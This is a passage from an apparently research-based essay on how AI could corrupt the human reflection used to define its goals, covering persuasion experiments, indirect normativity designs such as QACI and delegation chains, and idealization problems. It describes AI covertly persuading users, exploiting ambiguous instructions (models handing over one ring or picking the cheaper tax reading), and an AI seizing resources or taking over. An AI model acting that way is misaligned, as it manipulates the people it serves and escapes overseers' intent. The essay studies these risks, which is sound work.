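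Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that such changes can last. A week later, people whose answers they had switched still held views closer to the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for the false answers. Explaining one's view is normally part of good reflection, but here it strengthened a view that the researchers had planted.

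### Wei Dai's two problems

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described two ways AI could corrupt human values even if developers got it to try to do what its users want. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized his argument and responded to it in the Alignment Newsletter.

Well-meaning AIs could corrupt values by accident. Image-recognition systems that work well on ordinary photographs can fail on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs found or altered to make them fail. Wei Dai suspects that human judgment has similar weak points. An AI that searches for whatever people like most could find options that exploit these weak points, such as games far more addictive than today's. If people ask for moral arguments, it could sincerely offer some that are wrong but extremely persuasive. It could also give people new powers faster than their moral thinking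 could adapt. If the altered preferences become the standard for judging the AI, the result is still self-ratification, even though nobody intended to change the standard.

AIs could also corrupt people's values on purpose, on behalf of other owners or for goals of their own. Wei Dai thinks attackers have the advantage. An AI trying to convert someone can easily measure its success by checking whether the person has started to behave as intended, but an AI trying to protect that person has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Bob could block all outside messages, but he would also lose what he needs to think well.

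This contest favours people whose values are simple and settled. A zealot who is sure he needs no further moral development can tell his AI to block anything that might change his mind. Someone who doubts her own values can't do that, because blocking the messages that could mislead her would also block the ones that could help her. The idealized standard requires people to stay open to such messages.

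There is some evidence that AI is better at creating doubt than at removing it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI either to strengthen or to weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered participants' confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that an AI could raise it. If unsure people are easier to persuade, an attacker could start by making someone unsure, though the experiment did not test whether persuasion would then succeed.

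Some readers questioned whether a person's values can be wrong in the way that an image-recognition system is wrong when it misreads a picture of a cat, since values don't describe anything. Wei Dai replied that values probably make sense only in a limited range of situations and behave almost randomly outside it, and that it would be odd to treat those random reactions as what someone really wants. Another reader argued that people either can never recognize these failures, so nobody can fix them, or can recognize them and are already immune. But people can miss a mistake while someone is pressing them and recognize it a year later, or only with help, and an idealization procedure is meant to provide that time and help.

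Shah agreed that the problems were real and neglected, but disagreed about the solution. Wei Dai had suggested learning from people who live in a safe, familiar environment with their basic needs met, and ignoring everyone else's preferences where they differed. Shah often trusted people with a stake in the outcome more than sheltered people who reason about it from a distance. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that gets philosophy right on the first try without human feedback, and preferred to train the people who supervise AI to be more cautious and humble. He was somewhat confident that explicit reasoning would catch errors that quick intuitions miss. Wei Dai answered that intuition and reasoning do check each other, but both can fail in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe.

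Shah saw deliberate corruption as one harm that competing AI systems could do, much like the risk of war between nuclear powers, and thought it best to avoid such competition altogether. Wei Dai accepted that AIs might avoid open conflict by bargaining. But he expected the terms to reflect how strong each side was before the bargain, so people with complicated and uncertain values would still lose out.

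Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He differed mainly on what to work on first, and saw AI that does what its operators intend as a step towards protecting deliberation. People could leave trade, politics and defence to such systems, and take their time to work out what they want while the AIs keep them safe. Their conclusions would then depend much less on who was winning the competition in those areas.

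Christiano did not expect this separation to be complete, mainly because of persuasion. People need to talk to one another to learn and to settle disagreements, but every conversation is a chance to mislead. Rival communities could deliberate apart for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other. They could agree early on not to manipulate each other, although such promises are hard to check. He also worried that too much protection could let a group with poor habits of reasoning go on making the same mistakes indefinitely, when it would normally lose ground to better-informed rivals.

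Relying on AIs that follow their operators' intentions also gives rivals a reason to try to change those intentions. A rival who changes Bob's mind also gains the help of Bob's obedient AI. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises a similar concern, that the larger danger may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people are still not good enough at philosophy to keep persuasion from damaging how they reflect.

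### How persuasive AI is, and for how long

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

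Randomly chosen members of the public shifted people's views by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, who included four world champions and had been paid to research the issues, shifted them by 8.3 points. AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

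The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It produced replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did only as well as the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and how much participants thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

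Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the same proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported an earlier experiment in which 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month.

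Paid participants who sit down to discuss a policy may also be unusually open to persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a more natural setting by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

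Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument about politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no sign that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over outside them. Their reasoning is less reassuring about assisted reflection, because Bob has set aside a year to discuss the very question an AI might want to persuade him about. His situation is therefore closer to the open conversation than to the covert one.

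The same persuasive power can correct mistakes. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

Later work suggests that facts account for most of this effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of the conversation. Belief fell by 11.6 points on average when the AI had no instruction to persuade but could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments, and by 9.1 points when participants knew in advance that it would try to persuade them. Neither result differed detectably from that of the standard version. The fall was clearly smaller only when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned argument.

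But AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it changed beliefs substantially in both directions. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it far less effective at promoting the theories.

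These experiments are encouraging about false beliefs, because an assistant restricted to the truth is more likely to correct them than to spread them. They provide little evidence about changes of taste, because the researchers measured factual beliefs and policy opinions rather than what people care about most.

No one has run an experiment that resembles a year of reflection. Bob would have time to hear replies, ask friends and notice that an argument no longer impresses him, and AI's effects tend to fade, which suggests that a single push would often wear off. But he would also have hundreds of conversations rather than one, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. Even a temporary effect can matter if it comes at the right moment. If Bob records his verdict the same afternoon, a shift of 13 points will still decide the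 standard, even if it shrinks to 2 by the following autumn. And in a path-dependent process, a push that wears off may already have determined how he interpreted what came after it.

### What separates help from steering

El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish *rational persuasion*, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, from *manipulation*, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. By this distinction, a forged message is manipulative and an honest lecture is acceptable. The distinction is harder to apply to the two arguments about conspiracy videos. Both are fair, and an assistant that presents them accurately has persuaded Bob rationally at every step, yet the order it chose has determined what he thinks. If choosing the order counts as exploiting a bias, then so does every choice of order, including a careful teacher's.

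In the essays in *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann looks at the whole process by which someone's values change instead of at single messages. Ammann calls a change *legitimate* or *illegitimate* according to how it came about, whatever the person ends up valuing. This avoids having to choose between the original Bob and the believer as judges, because the distinction doesn't depend on which of them has better values.

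Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts supplying videos about it, and is obsessed within a few weeks. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between. Legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the change and can still slow, stop or redirect it.

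Ammann asks AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes nor to prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that protected Bob by always guiding him back to his original opinions would violate the second requirement. So would one that kept Daniel away from concerts because the last one bored him.

One commenter objected that some good changes can't be stopped halfway, and saw no reason to forbid such a change if the person would endorse it both now and after ideal reflection. Ammann saw the appeal of this, but doubted that there is always a single ideal self, or that anyone could know what it would accept. Ammann conceded that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes rule out a change that many people would welcome, such as magically turning everyone against war at the press of a button, but thought that abandoning legitimacy would risk something much worse.

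Designers can write Ammann's test into a procedure in advance, without first deciding what Bob should conclude. To be in control of the change, Bob needs to know how the assistant's choices are affecting him, as well as being free to leave. The Bob who hears his two arguments in an unlucky order seems to pass, because he chose to reflect and could have stopped at any time, but he couldn't redirect the process because he didn't know that the other order would have led him to a different conclusion. An assistant could help him understand its influence by telling him which material it left out and why, and by warning him that people who hear the arguments in the other order tend to disagree with him.

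Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI should be held to stricter standards on deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. Assisted reflection gives us a reason to agree. If a friend tells Bob only one side of a story, Bob still hears from many other people, and he probably knows the friend's prejudices. An assistant that selects most of what he reads for a year doesn't have to compete with as many other voices.

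### Safeguards

Designers could give Bob several assistants that argue with one another. Each has a reason to point out what the others have left out, so together they would deal with selective evidence better than a single honest assistant would. This works best if the assistants are evenly matched. Hackenburg and colleagues found that making more claims persuades people more, whether or not the claims are true, so an assistant that produces claims faster could win with a weaker case. Assistants built on the same model may also share a blind spot, and someone still has to decide which assistant speaks first.

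Limiting what an assistant does removes some of these problems. A tight cap on length and speed removes the AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders, but it can still persuade people. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that wrote about half as much reduced conspiracy beliefs roughly as well, so a modest cap may change little. Costello and colleagues showed that instructing an AI to be accurate helps against false arguments, but Herdagdelen's specialists followed an agent that was being honest.

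The designers can also keep some decisions from the assistant. If they fix the end date beforehand, the assistant can't choose a moment when Bob happens to agree with it. They can also toss a coin to set the order of the arguments. The coin may then decide Bob's verdict, which is a poor reason to treat the verdict as wise, but the toss removes one source of self-ratification because the assistant's actions don't affect how the coin lands.

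Warning people about AI persuasion may help protect them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared participants who read a general warning with a control group who did not, before an AI tried to change their views over at least three exchanges. In one experiment, a further group also learned the AI's specific motives. The intervention offered some protection, as the paper's title indicates. But in *Just the Facts*, knowing that the AI meant to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect on people's conspiracy beliefs. This could mean that a warning leaves people open to sound evidence, which would be good, but the two projects differed in too many ways to establish this.

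The evidence for taking breaks from the AI is stronger, because the persuasive effect of a single conversation about policy shrinks so much over several months. Bob could spend the last three months of his year without an assistant and record his verdict only at the end. Temporary enthusiasm would have time to fade, whereas the corrections in the 2024 conspiracy experiment lasted at least two months. But a break can't undo path dependence. Each Bob in the table holds a stable view, and going over his notes alone will make him surer of it. He would do better to spend part of the break with people who heard the arguments in a different order, and to work from records the assistant could not edit.

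None of this stops the AI being judged from influencing the standard while it is still advising Bob. A stronger arrangement keeps that AI away from him for the whole year and gives him assistants whose training and owners' profits don't depend on what he decides. Even then, Bob starts the year as he is, and the AI may have long been influencing his friends and the news he reads, which replacing the assistant doesn't change. To remove that influence too, designers would have to work out what Bob would have concluded in a deliberation that never takes place.

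## When the reflection is only hypothetical

An AI cannot tire Bob out, choose his reading or flatter him during a deliberation that never takes place. Several researchers have therefore proposed defining an AI's goal by what a person would conclude in an imaginary situation. The AI has to work out that conclusion and act on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*, because designers describe a way of finding the right goal instead of writing the goal down. *Indirect decision theory* gives a basic formula in which the value of a possible world is how good the person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

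The proposals differ over who reflects, in what surroundings, and how the conclusion reaches the AI.

### A person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described one such process precisely enough to write it as mathematics. He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first exact statement of a goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

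The definition combines an imaginary person, H, with an imaginary computer, T, that has unlimited speed and memory. H is a mathematical model of a real person. *Superintelligence 21*, a study guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the model as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data about that person. H works at T for as long as he likes and then produces a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

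Christiano announced the design in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. In the discussion there, he expected the person to first make himself a pleasant place to live and create some colleagues, perhaps copies of himself or people from a simulated Earth. Together they could spend ages on moral philosophy before choosing the number. The AI would not have to run any of this, because it could reason about the likely result, as we can, and conclude, for example, that the person would not reward it for torturing people.

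The only inputs are the brain data and a piece of mathematics. If researchers collect the data before they switch the AI on, nothing it later does to the real person can change what the model would output.

The number must still depend on how the AI behaves, because otherwise the AI would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Christiano suggested that the people at the computer could watch the AI reasoning about them when they decided how to reward it. One commenter warned that the AI might influence their decision just by being predictable, much as a negotiator known to be stubborn gets a better offer before he has said anything. The AI could then lead them to choose a goal that is easy to achieve.

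Another commenter replied that the people inside should take no input from the AI until they know enough to study it safely. If they did so, they could settle what they value before looking at the AI, so the AI could affect only their verdict on its conduct. But the definition doesn't require them to do this.

The person doing the reflecting would also have to stay sane and keep to the task. One reader suggested that someone confined for years with one obvious moral question might develop a mental illness or give the wrong answer out of spite. With unlimited computing power, they might create an attractive companion and never get back to work. Early choices about their surroundings could change their character, and so all their later choices.

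The person could even start a program that never ends, and then no number would come out. Christiano proposed a safeguard that would let the person run any program lasting less than, say, a million years without that risk. But he ultimately wanted the person to be free to run programs of any length, which rules out a fixed limit.

### Reflection in short stretches

The design can divide up the work so that nobody needs to spend a century at an imaginary computer. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a person who spends a few days on a question with the help of an oracle. The oracle instantly tells him his considered judgment on any other question, which is what he would conclude after a few days on it with the same kind of oracle. Someone deciding whether Bob should see conspiracy films could ask the oracle what the films leave out and how their viewers' lives turn out.

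*Humans consulting HCH* describes a similar arrangement, in which a person consults a perfect imitation of herself, which can consult another, and so on. It calls this the best precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though also a pretty problematic one. One weakness is that all the answers come from the same person, so a mistake she finds convincing can recur at every level.

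Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, starts from a stretch of time that somebody really lives through. A person receives a file, the question, and later produces another file, the answer. The AI has to work out what the answer would have been if the question had been different. The method in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* amounts to three steps:

1. Split a complete description of the world into the question file and everything else.
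2. Put a different question in the gap.
3. Work out how the altered world would have continued, and read whatever is in the place where the answer file was.

The new question might ask the person what an AI should aim for. If he needs more time than the interval allows, he can put his notes in the answer, and the AI can use them as the question for another run. A chain of runs could add up to centuries of thought, although each version of the person lives through only one short interval. If the interval ends before anybody switches the AI on, the AI can't affect the person during it.

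Orthogonal, the research organization where Leake developed the idea, has called QACI its best candidate for a formal goal. It planned to combine QACI with an AI that pursues whatever formal goal it receives. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson worked out a mathematical version that they believed filled in most of the critical details.

Finding the files is a serious difficulty, because a complete physical description of the world doesn't label the particles that store them. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists this "blob location problem" as a separate research topic. A method that extracts the right data from one world will usually return garbage in another, and the design relies on the correct results outweighing the garbage.

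Suppose 10 methods in 1,000 find the real answer file and the other 990 each return a different meaningless string. The real answer then turns up ten times and nothing else turns up more than once, so the AI can identify it. But if 20 of the faulty methods happen to find the same wrong file, that file will look like the answer.

### Choosing whom to trust next

Christiano later tried to avoid such strange settings. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mainly discuss how to make an AI honestly report what it knows, such as whether a burglar has tampered with the camera guarding a diamond. In an appendix, they ask how people could direct a powerful AI if researchers solved that problem. People couldn't just ask it whether the distant consequences of a plan would be good, because judging those consequences may take concepts nobody has yet.

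But a person, call her Ann, can judge what happens to her over the next 24 hours. The design therefore asks her only to choose whom she would trust to decide for her:

1. The AI considers many possible futures, which contain many versions of tomorrow's Ann. She asks it about them and picks the one she would most like to decide on her behalf. If one version has eaten and another has missed a meal, she will probably pick the one who has eaten.
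2. The AI predicts whom that version would pick from the same set of futures, whom the next one would pick, and so on.
3. After a great many steps, the AI chooses the action that it predicts the last delegate would like most.

Ann can also pick somebody else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser. The hope is that the delegates gradually become wise enough to judge questions that Ann can't yet understand. Meanwhile the AI has to keep people safe, meet their basic needs, and gather resources and influence that they can use once they have worked out what they want. It doesn't need to know the delegates' opinions in detail.

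Small errors of judgment could add up over a long chain. Christiano and colleagues answer that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's daily choices already affect who they become.

To prevent manipulation, the design separates the people who evaluate a future from the people who live in it. Gathering resources in a competitive economy is hard, and an AI might find it much easier to make future people delighted with whatever it has done. Their delight doesn't raise the AI's score, because people from a different possible future judge the outcome. These evaluators learn about the future they are judging by asking the AI what it predicts.

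The chain could still go wrong if somebody influences a delegate in a way Ann can't recognize. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after seeing it, a person decides to devote his time to making paperclips, and nothing in those five years looks like manipulation.

Their tentative defence is to compare him with versions of himself who saw other advertisements. Before seeing any of them, he would have had no strong preference among them. If 999 of 1,000 equally acceptable versions think the paperclip outcome is bad, the AI can discount the one who likes it, even if nobody understands how the advertisement persuaded him.

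Christiano and colleagues also describe a case that defeats this method. Suppose people can think properly only in the air they are used to, and any other mixture drives them mad too gradually for an observer to notice. If the AI compares 1,000 possible atmospheres, the majority verdict will come from people who have gone mad. They would therefore let the majority be overruled in favour of the conditions most like those humans are adapted to.

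Appealing to normal conditions helps with air, but it is less clear which conditions are normal for forming opinions. If only one version of Bob in a thousand turns against the conspiracy material, that version may have met a manipulator or an unusually good teacher.

### An instruction in plain words

Oleg Trott's 2024 proposal needs no formulas. Its title, "Do what I would have wanted you to do", is also the instruction for the AI. The AI uses whatever it knows about the speaker to predict what the speaker would have wanted, then acts on that prediction.

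One commenter recognized this as a version of coherent extrapolated volition for a single person. He pointed out that developers would still have to build a machine that reliably adopts the goal and make sure it predicts the speaker's wishes correctly. He thought that language models already had good factual knowledge of human values, so the second task may look easier than it did in 2012.

However, the instruction doesn't say what condition "would have wanted" depends on, so the AI would choose the idealization procedure, which the designers need to set in advance. They could add "if you had never existed", but then the AI would have to work out what that world would have been like.

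### People who guess that they are hypothetical

Christiano accepted that anyone who found himself with an apparently infinitely powerful computer would soon realize that his situation was hypothetical. He added that this realization would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. The model is supposed to show what the real person would value on reflection, but the real person never has this realization.

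The discovery matters because the hypothetical person decides what the AI will aim for. Wei Dai suggested that people's considered values might include a good deal of selfishness. If so, the hypothetical people might direct the AI to look after them instead of the human beings outside. They could do this without making a mistake or changing their values, because a selfish man wants good things for himself, and an exact copy of him would want them for the copy.

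Another comment on *Formalizing value extrapolation* compares the design to a trade. The AI cares only about the number, which the people at the computer choose. Those people care about our world, where the AI can act, so each side can give the other what it wants. If the people at the computer come to care more about their own world, they will ask for something different in return.

QACI could have the same problem. If the real question file contains only meaningless data, anyone who opens it and finds a message about the future of humanity can infer that he is in one of the AI's hypothetical worlds. He may care more about what happens to him when the interval ends than about the question.

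The delegation design is meant to avoid this. In a discussion of the 2021 report, Christiano said he would ideally like the delegates to be indistinguishable from real people, so that none could tell they were there only to help define a goal. A reader asked how the AI could ask the last delegate what Ann should do, since that delegate would be busy with her own life. The AI could put a copy of her in a virtual room and explain Ann's situation, but the copy would know she wasn't in the real world. Christiano replied that the AI should ideally ask each delegate only what she wants her own future to be like.

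### Predicting people so unlike real ones

An AI can follow a hypothetical person's judgment only if it can predict that judgment. In 2012, Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as its designers would understand roughly what the definition was for and learn more by watching people or asking them.

A critic replied with a thought experiment. Suppose the designers replace the brain data they give the AI with a short code, computed from the data with a *cryptographic hash*, a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. They define H as the person they would find by trying every possible set of data until one matched the code. This definition picks out the same person as before, and the designers can still be confident that he would object to torture. But the AI can't work out anything about him from the code. An exact definition of a standard may therefore be useless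 to the AI that has to follow it.

Real brain data would not be scrambled like this, but the critic also doubted that an early AI would have enough computing power to build a working model of a person from it. It was also unclear what the AI could usefully ask people, because nobody knows how to formally define a word such as "torture".

The AI might also do harm before it can make good predictions. One commenter worried that it would seize whatever resources it needed to work out the answer and destroy the human world by doing so. One reply was that other designs could do the same if their goals were as complicated to specify as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Another was that an AI able to see that it should take over the world would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This second reply assumes that the AI can already predict people's most basic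 wishes.

Christiano later said he changed the design partly because the predictions were difficult. An AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He was also somewhat concerned that people living in such unfamiliar conditions would reach different conclusions from ours. The 2021 version was supposed to need only easy predictions about people and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway.

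A reader pointed out that the delegates choose from a wide range of possible worlds, so the chain may lead to a world that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can gain power by predicting only the likely futures, so it might be bad at predicting people in unlikely ones. Christiano answered that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist. This would make them easier to predict, but Ann could no longer choose freely among all the people she might become.

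### People who would not undo their own past

The delegation design relies on people in possible futures to reveal when the AI has made a mistake. Suppose in one future the AI has failed to gather resources, and people find out only decades later, when they ask it for something it can't provide. The AI is still in the present, predicting all this, so it can choose a different first step. Christiano hoped the delegates would not know this was about to happen. They would just say what they wanted, and the AI would see that it couldn't provide it.

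He conceded that the strong form of this idea probably can't work. The delegates may become wiser and realize that something in their past was bad, but if they report it, the AI will choose a different path and they will never exist.

Suppose the AI would trick Ann into moving to another town, where she would marry and have a daughter. Twenty years later, a wise and well-informed Ann learns about the trick. If she condemns it, the AI will not play it, and her daughter will never be born. She may well say she is happy with what the AI did. Nobody is deceiving her by then, and she may have reflected as well as anyone could.

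Christiano thought that any approach would have trouble with people who later regret their early deliberation. He saw the delegates' unwillingness to undo the AI's early behaviour as a problem more specific to this design. People might look for signs that a possible future is their own and favour it for that reason. The AI would then have no reason to undo its early behaviour, and it would lose its incentive to gather resources for them, because they would approve of their future anyway.

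Designers could try to restore the incentive by scoring each future on how satisfied the people in it are. But the AI could then raise its score by making those people easy to satisfy. Christiano worried that restoring the incentive would require giving up the separation that protects people from manipulation.

He thought similar problems were even worse for many other proposals. For instance, if overseers in one situation judge what the AI does in others, they may rate their own world far above the alternatives. It seemed to him that some approaches avoided the problem only by being very vague about what "values" means.

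The people at the imaginary computer of 2012 have less reason to protect the AI's past conduct, because they don't owe their existence to anything it did in our world. But they lack that bias only because they live outside our world, and this also lets them tell that they are hypothetical.

### Judging what one has not lived through

Shah often trusted people with a stake in the outcome more than sheltered people reasoning from a distance, and he supported this view with the case of the journalist Christopher Hitchens. Hitchens had said that waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning, was an acceptable interrogation technique. Some people offered to waterboard him to see if he would change his mind, and he quickly did. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, since that is why interrogators use it, but the experience still taught him something. Someone who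 reflects in safety and comfort might similarly approve of things they would condemn if they had experienced them.

Christiano replied that people's idealized selves can choose whatever experiences they believe are best for reaching correct views, without the limits that technology and competition place on real people. Wei Dai added that they can wait until they have found a safe way to have those experiences, whereas real people often have to face strange new situations before they are ready.

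Shah accepted the answer. He had thought idealization was meant to keep people away from experiences that might corrupt their values, when it was meant to let them have such experiences only once they were ready. But he was still concerned that an idealized person might choose not to be waterboarded even if the experience was important for deciding what should happen to the real person.

Christiano's 2012 design offers a possible way around this, because the person can make copies of himself, and one copy could undergo the experience and tell the others about it. But a decent person might refuse to create someone in order to torture him, and a commenter made the same objection to simulating worlds full of suffering. The other copies would also have only a description of the experience, as Hitchens did before he underwent it himself.

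Letting people choose an experience when they are ready works best if the experience is brief and they can still weigh it afterwards. It works less well for the experience of believing the conspiracy theories, because that might itself convert Bob. If he instead sent a copy of himself to live among believers, the copy might be converted, and Bob could then only argue with it.

### Losing track of the world without the AI

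In an AI's first month, researchers could reasonably estimate what Bob would have wanted if the AI had never existed. They could look at what he said and did before, and at similar people who haven't used it. After twenty years, the AI may have affected his job, his marriage and the news he reads. It may have done the same to everyone else, which would leave nobody to compare him with. Some young adults will have been born only because their parents met through the AI, so there is no answer to what these young adults would have wanted without it.

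For people who would have existed anyway, there may still be a fact about what they would have wanted, and the AI can't change that fact. But estimates of what they would have wanted will get worse as the AI's effects spread.

Christiano and colleagues expect such questions to be difficult even without decades of change. An AI that plans by predicting the results of several possible actions can easily say how the future would differ if it chose another one. Saying what would happen if another AI made a different choice is much harder, because that AI is also weighing its options and predicting what others will do. They think this could remain an open problem even after researchers find a way to make an AI answer honestly.

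They also do not assume that the default outcome is safe, because it can include other sophisticated systems that manipulate people. If designers imagine a world without one particular AI, its competitors may still be influencing Bob there. Designers could remove that influence by imagining a world without any AI, but that world will differ more from the real one every year.

Using a person's brain data from before the AI began its work avoids having to reconstruct what the present would be like without the AI. But a commenter on the 2012 design argued that such a standard would become "increasingly obsolete" as people changed themselves. Christiano had answered that the person at the computer could simulate many kinds of minds, including those people turn themselves into. The commenter pointed out that most of these simulations would never run, because the AI would only reason about what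 they would show. A scan from 2012 may still exist in 2112, but an AI could have little idea what the scanned person would think of the people alive by then.

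## When several idealizations are equally defensible

Christiano's 2012 design lets a person reflect for a very long time with an unlimited computer, while Leake's asks the person for an answer within a short interval. Either is defensible as good reflection, yet they might give different verdicts on the same conduct. *Latitude* is the room for choice when several idealization procedures are equally defensible and give different verdicts.

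An AI can exploit the choice between equally defensible idealizations without changing anyone. Suppose it shows Bob conspiracy material because this earns money for its owner. When somebody objects, it looks for a defensible idealization under which Bob would approve. Perhaps he would disapprove after a month of reading the critics but approve after a month of living among believers. The AI cites the month among believers and points out, truthfully, that many people think nobody should condemn a way of life without trying it. It can later cite the month of reading to defend something else.

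In the notation *S* = *f*(*x*), the AI chose the procedure *f* after learning which one would result in approval. It didn't change Bob, any other input *x*, or the result any particular *f* would give. Comparing Bob with the man he would have been without the AI would therefore reveal nothing wrong with the test.

Language models can already exploit ambiguity in this way. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with users. A user then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct handed over exactly one, although when asked directly it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

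In another test, models had to apply a tax rule of the form "A and B or C", which has two readings. The researchers swapped the tax rates to see whether a model would keep to one reading or switch to whichever was cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that exploited this ambiguity most. Several other models exploited neither kind of ambiguity.

Choi and colleagues gave the models a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the experiments show what models may do with such a goal, not how often they have one. The request for rings also had an obvious intended meaning that an overseer could point to, but there is no such meaning when several idealizations are equally defensible.

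### Why full information leaves so much open

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes three problems with treating an idealized self as the authority on what someone should value: indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

Many idealized selves may have an equal claim to represent the same person, which is called the problem of indeterminacy. If engineers build a robot to maximize paperclips and store that goal in a known place, they can make the robot smarter and check that the goal is still there. But people's values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits, so nobody can check whether an idealization procedure has preserved those values.

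Even a rule as natural as "give the person all the information" leaves a lot undecided, because the order in which he learns things may matter and facts alone don't settle conflicts between his desires. Taking in all that information would also require a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that he can't explain to the original Joe. Galaxy Joe says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have discovered something precious or lost touch with everything the original Joe cared about.

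Designers could ask the person which procedure to use, but his current preferences about procedures may conflict, or depend on which books he happened to read first. Asking his idealized self instead is circular and brings back Yudkowsky's "flongy" problem, because the designers must already have chosen how to idealize him.

Looking for a procedure that the resulting person would endorse doesn't help much, because a man brainwashed into loving paperclips will probably say that the brainwashing opened his eyes. Designers could add checks, such as having ten copies of him examine each step for a thousand years, but they could just as defensibly choose a hundred copies or a billion years.

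Passivity is the problem of always looking to someone else for an answer. A man might try to value whatever his idealized self would value. But even if he became that self, with all the information he could want, he would still be asking what his idealized self would value. At some point he has to decide, and Carlsmith thinks such choices partly create a person's values. If so, Bob could choose differently in two equally careful reflections without making a mistake in either.

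### Comparing lives that nobody could live together

A fully informed person is supposed to compare the lives open to them, but Sobel argued in 1994 that no single point of view allows this. One of his objections, as set out in a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by crazy88, is that a person's idealized selves at 30 and at 60 may disagree, and picking one of them seems arbitrary.

Sobel also argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another with an open mind. The remedy he finds most plausible is for the idealized person to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering years of devout belief may be very different from having lived them as a believer, and the process might also drive the person mad.

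Even if a person's idealized self stays sane, he might see his ordinary self as he would see himself after a severe brain injury, and conclude that his ordinary self would be better off dead. That judgment could reflect how much he would lose by becoming ordinary again rather than how bad an ordinary life is.

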